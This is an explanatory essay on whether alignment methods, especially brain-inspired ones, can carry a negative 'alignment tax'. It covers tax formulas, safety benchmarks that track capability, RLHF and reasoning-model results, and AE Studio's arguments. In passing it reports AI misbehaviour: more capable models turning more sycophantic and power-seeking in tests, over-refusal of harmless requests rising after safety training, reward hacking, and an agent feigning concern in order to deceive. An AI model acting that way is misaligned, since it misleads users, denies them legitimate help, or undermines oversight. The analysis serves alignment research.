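# Could brain-inspired AI be safer and more capable at once? The evidence on negative alignment taxes

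## What a negative alignment tax is and how one would be measured

In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend, and keeping it from doing harm. This work takes time and computing power, and the finished system may do worse at other tasks than it otherwise would have. Researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Paul Christiano credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", aligning the system makes it useless.

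A safety method has a negative alignment tax if it makes a system more capable as well as safer, so even a developer with no interest in safety would want to use it. The company AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024) that such methods probably exist and that human social cognition is a good place to look for them.

"Brain-inspired" covers several different practices. Some researchers train networks on recordings of brain activity. Others copy a particular mechanism, such as the way people use similar representations for themselves and for others. Still others model an AI system's rewards on the brain's innate drives, or borrow the brain's architecture. Papers that use recordings often report "brain alignment", meaning how well a model's internal activity predicts the activity recorded in a brain. "Brain similarity" is a clearer name, because the measure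 has no necessary connection with human goals, and humans can themselves have harmful goals.

### Putting a number on the tax

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, separated three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, the expense of development, and the delay before deployment. An experiment can usually measure only the lost performance, but the other two matter to the comparison, because money and compute spent on safety could have gone into capability. The fair question is therefore what each system can do on the same budget. Let C be that budget, counting training, safety work and the compute that the system uses each time it answers. Let P_u(C) be the score of the unaligned system on some test of capability, and P_a(C) the score of the aligned one. The proportional tax is

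$$T(C) = \frac{P_u(C) - P_a(C)}{P_u(C)}$$

A value of 0.1 means that alignment reduced capability by a tenth. Zero means that it left capability unchanged, and a value below zero is a negative tax.

A hypothetical example shows why the formula should include the compute budget. An unaligned model solves 60 of 100 problems with one attempt at each. Its developers add a safety step in which the model drafts an answer, reviews the draft for harm and writes a second version. The aligned model also solves 60, so the tax on raw scores is zero, but it uses twice the compute per problem. With the same compute, the unaligned model could make two attempts at each problem and keep the better one. If it then solved 66, the tax at equal compute would be (66 − 60)/66, or about 9%. If the aligned model had solved 63, the tax would have been −5% on raw scores but still about 4.5% at equal compute.

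Leike prefers to measure the loss as the extra compute the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% if the model must produce four answers and keep the best on a tenth of tasks, but counting only the extra runs, as his first figure does, gives 30%.) In the invented case, the aligned model needs double the compute to reach 60, so the same method has a tax of 9% in capability and 100% in compute. Both figures are valid, and they differ because doubling the compute produces only a few more correct answers.

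Published definitions are looser than this, and some exclude a negative tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so the tax can be positive or negative, but the definition leaves out the budget. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference but sets every negative value to zero, so a model that improves has a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "inevitably" brings.

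One reader of AE Studio's post thought that an alignment tax cannot fall below zero, because a developer who does not care about safety can take whatever part of a method raises capability and leave out the rest. For example, if an agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it, checking for both ethical consequences and efficacy takes slightly longer than checking for efficacy alone. AE Studio replied that in some techniques the gain in capability is integral to how the technique works. The reader's objection holds if the aligned system is compared with the best conceivable unaligned one. But experiments compare systems that people have built, so a measured tax can still be negative. How much a negative tax means depends on how hard the experimenters tried to build a good unaligned system for the comparison.

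### Moving along the trade-off and shifting it

Many safety methods can be applied more or less strongly, and applying them more strongly makes a system safer but less useful. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports an unusually clear example, in which a single setting controls how strongly the alignment training acts on a model. With the setting at 0, the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.22% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 56.37% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the setting at 2.0, GSM8K fell to 65.50% and TruthfulQA rose to 61.05%. The trade-off was milder on Llama 3.1 8B, where TruthfulQA rose by nearly seven points and GSM8K fell by only about two.

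A better training method can reduce how much capability a model loses when it is made safer. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compared two ways of training reasoning models (language models that write out long chains of thought before answering) to refuse harmful requests, using the same refusal data for both. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension of that product, its rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can take. They found that a rank of one was enough for the refusal training.

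The researchers saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data and plotted each copy's safety against its reasoning accuracy. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but worse at reasoning, while LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most or all of their accuracy, across models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers argue that refusal depends on very few directions in the network, and that full fine-tuning disturbs dozens of others that reasoning needs. LoRA's advantage disappeared when they started from an ordinary instruction-following model instead of a reasoning model. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

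LoRA improved the whole tradeoff curve, at least relative to full fine-tuning, but that does not establish a negative tax. A new method can beat an old one at every level of safety and still leave the aligned model less capable than the original. AE Studio calls for techniques that "shift the entire tradeoff curve" until the aligned system beats its unaligned counterpart on both safety and capability. By that standard, LoRA's results are mixed. The 7B model improved slightly on the reasoning tests, while the 14B model lost a little on coding and the 8B model on competition mathematics.

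### Three quantities under one name

Another commenter on AE Studio's post pointed out that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities:

- the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and building the nearest dangerous one, where "nearest" means the one that takes the least further technical work;
- the expected difficulty of building transformative AI given that it turns out safe, minus the expected difficulty of building whatever kind is likely to arrive, safe or not;
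- the average amount by which effort spent on alignment takes away from the usefulness of AI.

Alignment work can make AI systems more useful on average while safe systems remain harder to build than dangerous ones. Suppose the nearest dangerous system is 100 units of work away and the nearest safe one is 150, so the nearest-system gap is 50. Suppose also that nine in ten of the likely outcomes are dangerous systems that take 110 units on average, and the tenth is a safe one that takes 160. The expected work for whatever system arrives is 115 units, compared with 160 for a safe one, so the expected gap is 45. Now an alignment team spends five units of work finding a training technique that makes every AI system more useful and brings all of these systems ten units closer. The technique saves twice as much work as it took to find, so the average effect on usefulness is a gain. The nearest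 dangerous system is now 90 units away and the nearest safe one is 140. Both gaps are unchanged, and the dangerous system will arrive sooner than it would have without the technique.

The commenter called it "way too hasty" to describe such a state of affairs as optimistic. AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that its hopes rest on techniques so useful that anyone who wants the most capable AI would have to adopt them over equally powerful techniques that do nothing for safety. Such techniques would narrow the gaps themselves. This is a much stronger claim than saying that some piece of alignment research improved a benchmark, and no laboratory experiment tests it. Experiments with current networks can show whether one method helped or hurt one system. Those results are evidence about the average effect of alignment work, but applying them to the two gaps requires a further argument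 about what developers will do.

### When safety scores follow capability

A negative alignment tax would show up as safety and capability rising together, but a bad safety test would produce the same result. If a test rewards general competence, any improvement to the model counts as an improvement in safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the axis along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

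Several well-known safety tests had a higher correlation with capability than that. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which asks models to recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences. Other tests had a negative correlation. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back, it was −66.8%, so more capable models were more sycophantic. For MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records harmful and power-seeking choices, it was −49.9%. More capable models seem to be better at recognising what is right without being better at doing it.

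If a training signal taken from brains makes a model better at everything, including TruthfulQA, it may have raised only the model's general capability. A fall in sycophancy alongside those gains would be stronger evidence of a safety benefit, because sycophancy usually rises with capability. However, these correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier, and they compare different models, not one model before and after a change. Within a single model, safety and capability scores can move in opposite directions, as they did when the alignment dial raised TruthfulQA and lowered GSM8K. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, correlates almost perfectly with accuracy across language models (95.5%) but may still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model. A high correlation is therefore a reason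 to ask for a control, ideally another change that raises capability by the same amount but has nothing to do with safety.

### Four tests

These considerations give four tests for any claim that a method has a negative tax.

1. Safety gain. The system must do better on a measure of safety that does not simply follow capability, and preferably on cases that the training did not cover.
2. Capability held. Scores on a broad set of tasks must not fall, and for a negative tax they must rise by more than chance would explain. Breadth matters because alignment training can do damage where the usual benchmarks do not look. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects earlier findings that it worsens calibration and narrows the variety of a model's outputs. Refusing harmless requests is a loss of capability too.
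3. Matched baseline. The comparison system must have had the same data, compute and tuning effort, and lack only the feature under test.
4. Survival at scale. The effect must persist as models grow, which takes measurements at several sizes.

The tax should also be measured across model sizes, because it does not always change with size in the same direction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an independent preprint, proposes bringing each model to the same safety target, then recording the capability lost or the equivalent amount of training compute. A related measure is the effort needed to reach the target. Canale models that effort as a power of model size, so an exponent below 1 means that effort grows more slowly than the model does. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting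 risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify. The local slopes for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 among the largest models, so measuring only the small models would have given too optimistic a forecast.

### What ordinary methods cost

A brain-inspired method has to be compared with its rivals, the most important of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. By Leike's account, the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and mixing the original kind of training text back in recovered most of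 the loss but not all. He guessed that the work cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For most users that was a large negative tax on usability, though Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may impose a tax of their own.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in the same year that the sign of the tax depends on model size. According to Canale's summary, RLHF reduced the performance of models below about 10 billion parameters and improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion on tests that include no worked examples. This is the best-known precedent for a negative tax, and the method is not based on neuroscience. It also shows why the baseline is hard to choose. A raw language model continues text whether or not the continuation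 answers the question, so part of the gain may be ability that the larger models already had and that RLHF made easier to elicit. Human raters also reward helpfulness along with harmlessness, and the reader who held that the tax cannot fall below zero doubted that a model trained on helpfulness alone would be any less capable than one trained on both.

The question came up again in 2025 with reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. Reasoning training had raised that model's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning. Sun and colleagues later used a more elaborate method. They reward a model for recognising harmful intent as it reasons, and they remove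 the part of any safety update that would work against reasoning. The table applies the formula above to the scores from both papers, without correcting for compute.

| Method and model | Safety, before → after | Capability, before → after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.40 → 32.49 | +48.8% |
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.40 → 56.31 | +11.2% |
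| SAVeR², 1.5B | safe-reasoning score 15.80 → 40.09 | 45.94 → 47.39 | −3.2% |
| SAVeR², 7B | safe-reasoning score 31.69 → 78.01 | 65.50 → 64.82 | +1.0% |
| SAVeR², 14B | safe-reasoning score 46.32 → 81.24 | 73.35 → 73.84 | −0.7% |
| SAVeR², 671B | safe-reasoning score 47.11 → 78.40 | 86.63 → 85.29 | +1.5% |

(Capability is an average over three reasoning tests for s1.1-32B, an average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for the three smaller SAVeR² models, and the knowledge test MMLU alone for the largest.)

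Training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training, when it averaged 40.76. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable if safety training follows reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman later contradicted this by training on the same DirectRefusal data with LoRA, which caused little or no loss of reasoning ability, though their models were smaller. Much of the tax came from the training method rather than from safety itself.

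Two of the SAVeR² rows show a negative tax, but neither is strong evidence for one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gain comes mainly from one coding test and a mathematics competition on which the improvement was one problem out of thirty. More seriously, Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems into the safety training. A matched baseline would therefore be the same model trained on the same reasoning problems without a safety reward, not the model before training. When they left out the reasoning data at 7 billion parameters, both capability scores in that comparison fell. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4.67% in the original model to 22.33%, which the capability averages do not include.

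Small capability gains and losses are both common after alignment training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares untreated models of 3–4 billion parameters with versions trained using each of six preference-training methods. One method, SimPO, raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B from 6.33 to 6.62 but lowered that of SmolLM-3B from 4.84 to 4.59. Another, ORPO, lowered the Llama model's score to 2.12. A negative tax of 4 or 5% on a single model is therefore weak evidence that a method improves capabilities in general. Safety work can also begin earlier, during the initial training on text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents at that stage and reports only a "marginal effect on general capabilities", which its authors hope to remove.

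The broadest recent measurement comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to address ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and kept what worked. A method counted only if it passed a check on three capability tests. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the safety gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

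This ordinary approach therefore does well on safety gain and scale, but its effect on capability is less clear. MMLU scores held or rose for eight of the ten reported methods and GSM8K scores for seven, with a loss of ten points for the method against reward hacking. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, fell for all ten methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every one of those methods still passed because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, a check with 200 test prompts detects only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is statistically conclusive, but chance is an unlikely explanation for drops in all ten, even though the runs share their prompts and some of their target models. The most likely explanation is a modest positive tax on following instructions.

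## The argument that the brain shows a way to both, and what researchers say

The case for brain-inspired methods starts from the fact that people can learn an enormous range of tasks, and most people, most of the time, get along with others without doing serious harm. If some of the same brain mechanisms support both this ability and this behavior, copying them might make an AI system more capable and safer at once.

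1. Humans are generally intelligent and mostly cooperative.
2. Both traits come partly from the way the brain works.
3. Some brain mechanisms make people competent and cooperative at the same time. Examples are theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), empathy and self-modelling.
4. A developer who copied these mechanisms into an AI system would gain capability and safety together.
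5. Competitors would have to adopt the same design to keep up, so it would spread even among developers who don't care about safety.

The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, defends the claims about humans. It describes people as the only known agents with general intelligence and attributes human cooperation "in part" to the architecture of the brain. The claims about shared mechanisms and competition come mainly from AE Studio.

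### AE Studio's version

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio conjectured that human brains run "core prosocial algorithms" that engineers could build into AI. Its candidates include theory of mind, empathy, self-other overlap (the use of similar internal representations for oneself and for others), and attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. AE Studio thinks all of these help an agent include other agents' interests in its own goals. It expects that an AI system with the right selection of them would automatically consider how its decisions affect others, and would be no more inclined to kill everyone than most people are.

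AE Studio gives two reasons to expect a gain in capability. Many social skills may depend on taking other people's interests into account, and people would rather work with an AI system they can trust. But the negative taxes it could point to in 2024 were from RLHF and from rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, neither of which came from its brain-inspired work. Its evidence for the second was OpenAI's o1 models, though a commenter noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training them that way.

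In February 2025 AE Studio addressed the argument to policymakers in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. AE Studio thinks aligned AI could follow the same course as renewable energy, beginning as an expense and ending as the product that buyers prefer. Solar power cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable energy in 2015 because it was cheaper and its price was more stable.

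The essay supports this with ten research papers, none of which it presents as brain-inspired. By its own summaries, four report better mathematics, reasoning or planning but no gain on a safety test. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to keep the loss of capability small, so the tax is low but still positive. The papers are evidence that techniques related to alignment can improve a model, but not that safer systems will outperform less safe ones. AE Studio adds in a footnote that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models have more ways to get around oversight.

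AE Studio has since changed its position. Its website now lists RLHF, its main example of a negative tax in both earlier pieces, among the methods that shape a model's behaviour without aligning "the model underneath". The company expects future models to keep learning after deployment. It argues that alignment will survive this learning only if it also makes the model more capable, because further improvement will then select for it. This argument concerns what a single model will keep as it learns, rather than which designs developers would choose, as the earlier one did.

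The new version still has the weakness that further learning preserves whatever part of a mechanism improves performance, which may not be the safe part. Training a sales agent to close more deals would improve its predictions of how customers will react, but would not by itself preserve any concern for whether they needed the product. AE Studio's research programme also extends beyond neuroscience, and the company backs many neglected ideas at once because it believes each has only a small chance of being the one that matters.

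### A roadmap with a different aim

Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals using a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, including those an attacker has designed to cause errors. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they literally said. Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended, for instance by examining its internal workings. They add a separate label, simulation, for attempts to emulate a whole mind along with everything that makes it safe.

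| Proposal | What researchers would do | Part of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond, find out what makes those responses robust, and build it into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings of neural activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the measured activity of its neurons | Simulation |
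| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up probabilistic models of human thought | Simulation, assurance |
| Brain data for fine-tuning | Train AI systems further on brain recordings | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train abilities in roughly the order in which animals evolved them | Specification |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer which objectives and rewards drive learning in the brain | Specification |
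| Neuroscience for interpretability | Study artificial networks with tools developed for studying brains | Assurance |

When judging a proposal's likely impact, Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". They point out that researchers have mostly used neuroscience to make AI more capable, and they see a promising niche in using it for safety alone. AE Studio has a different goal. Suppose two methods make a model equally safe, but the first leaves its capability unchanged and the second raises it by a fifth, an alignment tax of −20%. AE Studio would choose the second, because rival developers would want it too. Mineault and colleagues' criterion favours the first, but a developer indifferent to safety would have little reason to use it.

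Not every contributor to the roadmap shares this preference. The six who wrote its section on cognitive architectures want systems "qualitatively safer and more capable than those available today". They also describe a mechanism that could improve both safety and capability. People seem to have innate assumptions about the physical and social world, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. These assumptions let people learn from few examples, and also help them explore unfamiliar places safely and pick up appropriate behaviour quickly.

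The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wrote the section on an evolutionary curriculum, hopes for a similar double benefit. Under this curriculum, an AI system would first learn to perceive and move, then to plan, and later to reason abstractly. Zador expects the system to need less data as a result. He also thinks people could "domesticate" such systems, much as they domesticated animals whose neural circuits resemble their own.

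### Whether people are a safe model to copy

Humans are a flawed model for safe AI. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and great intelligence does not make a person good. Copying one admirable person would not solve the problem, because a simulation could get physical details wrong or meet different circumstances, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. The roadmap proposes copying selectively, keeping the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation while leaving out the known flaws.

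Copying the brain selectively requires knowing what each mechanism does. Neuroscientists often distinguish the problem that a brain system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Mineault and colleagues think it is easiest to choose what to copy at the level of problems and algorithms. But they warn that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, and that a strong bet on either of those levels may miss crucial details.

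In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault writes that neuroscientists still cannot fully explain why people resist adversarial examples, how people balance competing rewards, or how people simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. That last ability is central to AE Studio's case, so a developer who wanted to copy it would have to work from an incomplete description.

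It is also unclear how much of human cooperation comes from the brain's design and how much from experience. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that people learn most of their values from data, using fairly simple and general learning rules. On this view, large synthetic datasets that demonstrate human values would be a likelier source of a negative tax than any special mechanism in the brain. AE Studio agreed that such datasets could have a negative tax. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose work the roadmap summarises, instead emphasises innate circuits, to which he ultimately traces all human motives. Language models trained on human writing may already have much of what the brain could offer if the commenter is right, but may lack the most important part if Byrnes is.

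Even a faithful copy would work in unfamiliar conditions. Human cooperation developed among people of roughly equal strength, who could usually punish a cheat. AE Studio rejects the idea that kindness is only a strategy for such conditions, and quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares on how people strain to explain their own altruism as selfishness. But sincere kindness could still depend on the circumstances that produced it. No human has been in the position of an AI system far more capable than everyone around it, and the record of absolute rulers, who come closest, is discouraging.

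### Whether concern for others makes an agent less effective

Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that an agent with one goal must do worse at that goal if it also has to serve another. AE Studio replied that other agents' interests should be part of the agent's own goals, and that many important social skills may depend on this.

The objection is sound if both agents have the same options. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its original goal and the benefit to others can never achieve the original goal better than an agent that maximises that goal alone. Suppose an AI agent negotiates with suppliers for a buyer. A hard bargain saves the buyer 10 and gives the suppliers nothing, while a fair bargain saves the buyer 8 and gives the suppliers 6. An agent that counts only the buyer's savings takes the hard bargain. An agent that also counts the suppliers'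 benefit, at half weight, values the hard bargain at 10 and the fair one at 11, so it takes the fair one and saves the buyer 20% less. A buyer who wants only the savings is worse off, even if the suppliers' benefit is called one of the agent's own goals.

AE Studio's point about social skills is a better reply, because it implies that the two agents have different options. Perhaps suppliers will share their cost figures only with an agent they trust. The considerate agent might then find a third bargain that saves 12 and gives the suppliers 6. The selfish agent could not reach that bargain, so the tax on savings would be −20%.

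However, a selfish agent that convincingly pretended to be considerate could get the same figures, then use them to bargain harder. Theory of mind helps with pretending as much as with cooperating, so copying it alone could make a system both more capable and more dangerous. The argument depends on mechanisms whose advantages come only with real concern for others. Empathy is a plausible candidate, but AE Studio has to show that a system could not get the same advantages by imitating it.

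### What copying would require

Mineault and colleagues describe many of their proposals as embryonic, with much of the thinking still in white papers, blog posts and short talks. Neuroscience also progresses more slowly than AI. By their estimates, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. If those rates held, over 5.2 years the number of neurons recorded would double with electrodes and grow nearly tenfold with imaging, while AI computing power would grow between 75 and 1,350 times. A developer who waited for a good description of the brain's social mechanisms would probably be overtaken by competitors who went ahead without it.

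Developers can also get information about people more cheaply than by recording their brains. Mineault and colleagues expect brain recordings to be worth collecting when behaviour doesn't reveal what a developer wants to know, such as a person's hidden intentions, or when recordings provide more information for the money. Their benchmark is 10 bits per second, one estimate of the most that people convey through many kinds of behaviour (another estimate puts speech at about 39). Researchers have decoded speech from electrodes at about 13 bits per second, and text from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, at about 7. These tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that recordings don't provide much more information than behaviour does, and scanners are expensive to run. A fair test of brain data would therefore compare it with whatever human ratings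 the same money could buy.

### Whether competition would spread the safe part

RLHF is AE Studio's best evidence that competition can spread an alignment method. The leading laboratories all adopted it, in AE Studio's view because they could not compete without it. But developers have a commercial reason to adopt only the parts of a method that customers will pay for, which is why one reader doubted that an alignment tax could ever be negative. Developers may also adopt only part of a brain-inspired method. Byrnes separates the brain's learning machinery from the circuits that supply its innate drives, so a laboratory could copy the learning machinery and leave out the drives that make people care about one another.

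Solar power is also a mixed precedent. AE Studio itself says in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* that solar became cheap through deliberate research and policy support as well as large-scale production. The company proposes similar support for AI alignment. Governments would offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that use the best alignment methods, and would require data centres on federal land to devote some computing power to alignment research that does not hold back capability. If a method needs this help, competition alone does not yet force every firm to adopt it.

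A commenter asked whether officials could tell real alignment work from capability work that companies had relabelled to collect the subsidy. That would be hard, because scores on several well-known safety benchmarks closely track general capability. The comparison with energy also has a more basic flaw, which is that an alignment technique that raises capability can also improve a dangerous AI system, whereas a better solar panel does nothing for a coal plant.

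Some critics think faster progress is itself the danger. One of them argued under *The case for a negative alignment tax* that RLHF makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to build more of it while the problem of controlling it remains unsolved. The critic gave the example of spam, where the same technique can train a program to write it or to catch it, and writing it is easier. RLHF also teaches models to avoid actions people can recognise as bad, which may hide the failures alignment researchers need to see. AE Studio replied that without such training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. It added that companies will build more powerful AI anyway, so it is better that they do so with alignment methods they want to use.

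That reply assumes that the research doesn't affect the pace of AI. A defender of the "clean energy" essay had argued that uncertainty about timelines makes progress on alignment even more desirable. A commenter replied that they would agree if nothing the researchers did affected timelines, but that a method that improves capability does affect them.

The disagreement is about whether a method's safety benefit outweighs the loss of time for other safety research when the method brings advanced AI forward. Suppose that a method lowers the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI by three percentage points, and that each year of other safety research would lower it by two. If the method brings advanced AI forward by one year, the risk still falls by one point overall, but if it does so by two years, the risk rises by one point. This trade-off does not arise in AE Studio's "best imaginable case",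 a technique that is certain to eliminate the existential risk and that every competitor has to adopt. For anything less, the answer depends on quantities that nobody can estimate with confidence. AE Studio itself advises against pressing ahead with capability work while robust methods of this kind do not exist.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio traces its 2024 argument partly to a survey it had run that spring. As AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* explains, about 125 alignment researchers answered questions about their personalities, their values and their views of the field. The company found nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then predicted how the alignment community as a whole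 would answer. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give the full wording of two statements about capability research:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

About 70% of respondents somewhat or strongly disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capability work.

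AE Studio later described the sample as more than one hundred grant-funded researchers, which slightly overstates the number. It had earlier put the funded share at about 80%, or roughly 100 people, and it donated $40 for each eligible respondent, a total of $3,720, which implies 93 eligible respondents. One commenter gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, and suspected that it had attracted mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about three-quarters of the sample had done alignment work for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Two respondents complained that the questions about capability research were unclear.

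Even a perfect sample would not settle much, because neither statement is about the brain or about whether a safer system can also be more capable. Someone who believes that every safety method has a drawback could reject both statements. They might think that useful safety research justifies a small chance of advancing capabilities, and that a laboratory can pursue two goals that sometimes conflict. More than 60% of respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Even with the smallest possible overlap, about 30% of the sample must have supported this while rejecting a ban on alignment research that might advance capabilities.

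Berg and colleagues interpret the answers to mean that capability research is moving too fast for alignment work to add much to it. If they are right, there is less reason to worry that alignment research will hasten dangerous systems. But the adoption argument also weakens, because competitors have little reason to copy a method that adds little to capability.

Other answers in the survey bear more directly on brain-inspired methods, and they are mixed. Respondents were least excited about theoretical work, the category in which AE Studio expected its own neglected approaches to fall. But more than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, and some recommended brain-like AI in their written answers as a neglected direction with a potentially high impact.

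## Copying the brain's reward system

To copy human cooperation into an AI system, a developer would have to know which part of the brain produces it. Steven Byrnes attributes it to innate circuits rather than the brain's learning machinery, and he has been trying since at least 2022 to figure out how those circuits work.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few smaller areas. At birth it is nearly blank, like a neural network with random weights. Over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in detail. These circuits supply innate drives,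 which act as the reward function does in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn reward. Eating when hungry is rewarding, pain is punishing, and Byrnes thinks there are dozens of other drives.

*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, explains why the brain needs so many innate rewards. A reward for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards, which differ by species. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. The steering subsystem also has its own visual area, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished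 processing the scene.

These innate detectors are much cruder than human motives. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. The genome cannot specify which neurons will represent one, because each brain forms its concepts through experience. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to cry, flee or laugh. It keeps its connections to inputs that improve the prediction, and its other connections weaken. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum.

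### How another person's distress could come to matter

A toy version shows how this might work. Take a child with an innate reaction, s, to the sound of crying. It is 1 when someone nearby cries and 0 when everyone is calm. The child's cortex has already learned four concepts: "my friend", "hurt", "crying" and "playground". Each has a value x that is 1 when the child is thinking of it and 0 otherwise. The predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

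$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

After each experience, every weight changes in proportion to the error, where η is a small learning rate:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - p)\,x_i$$

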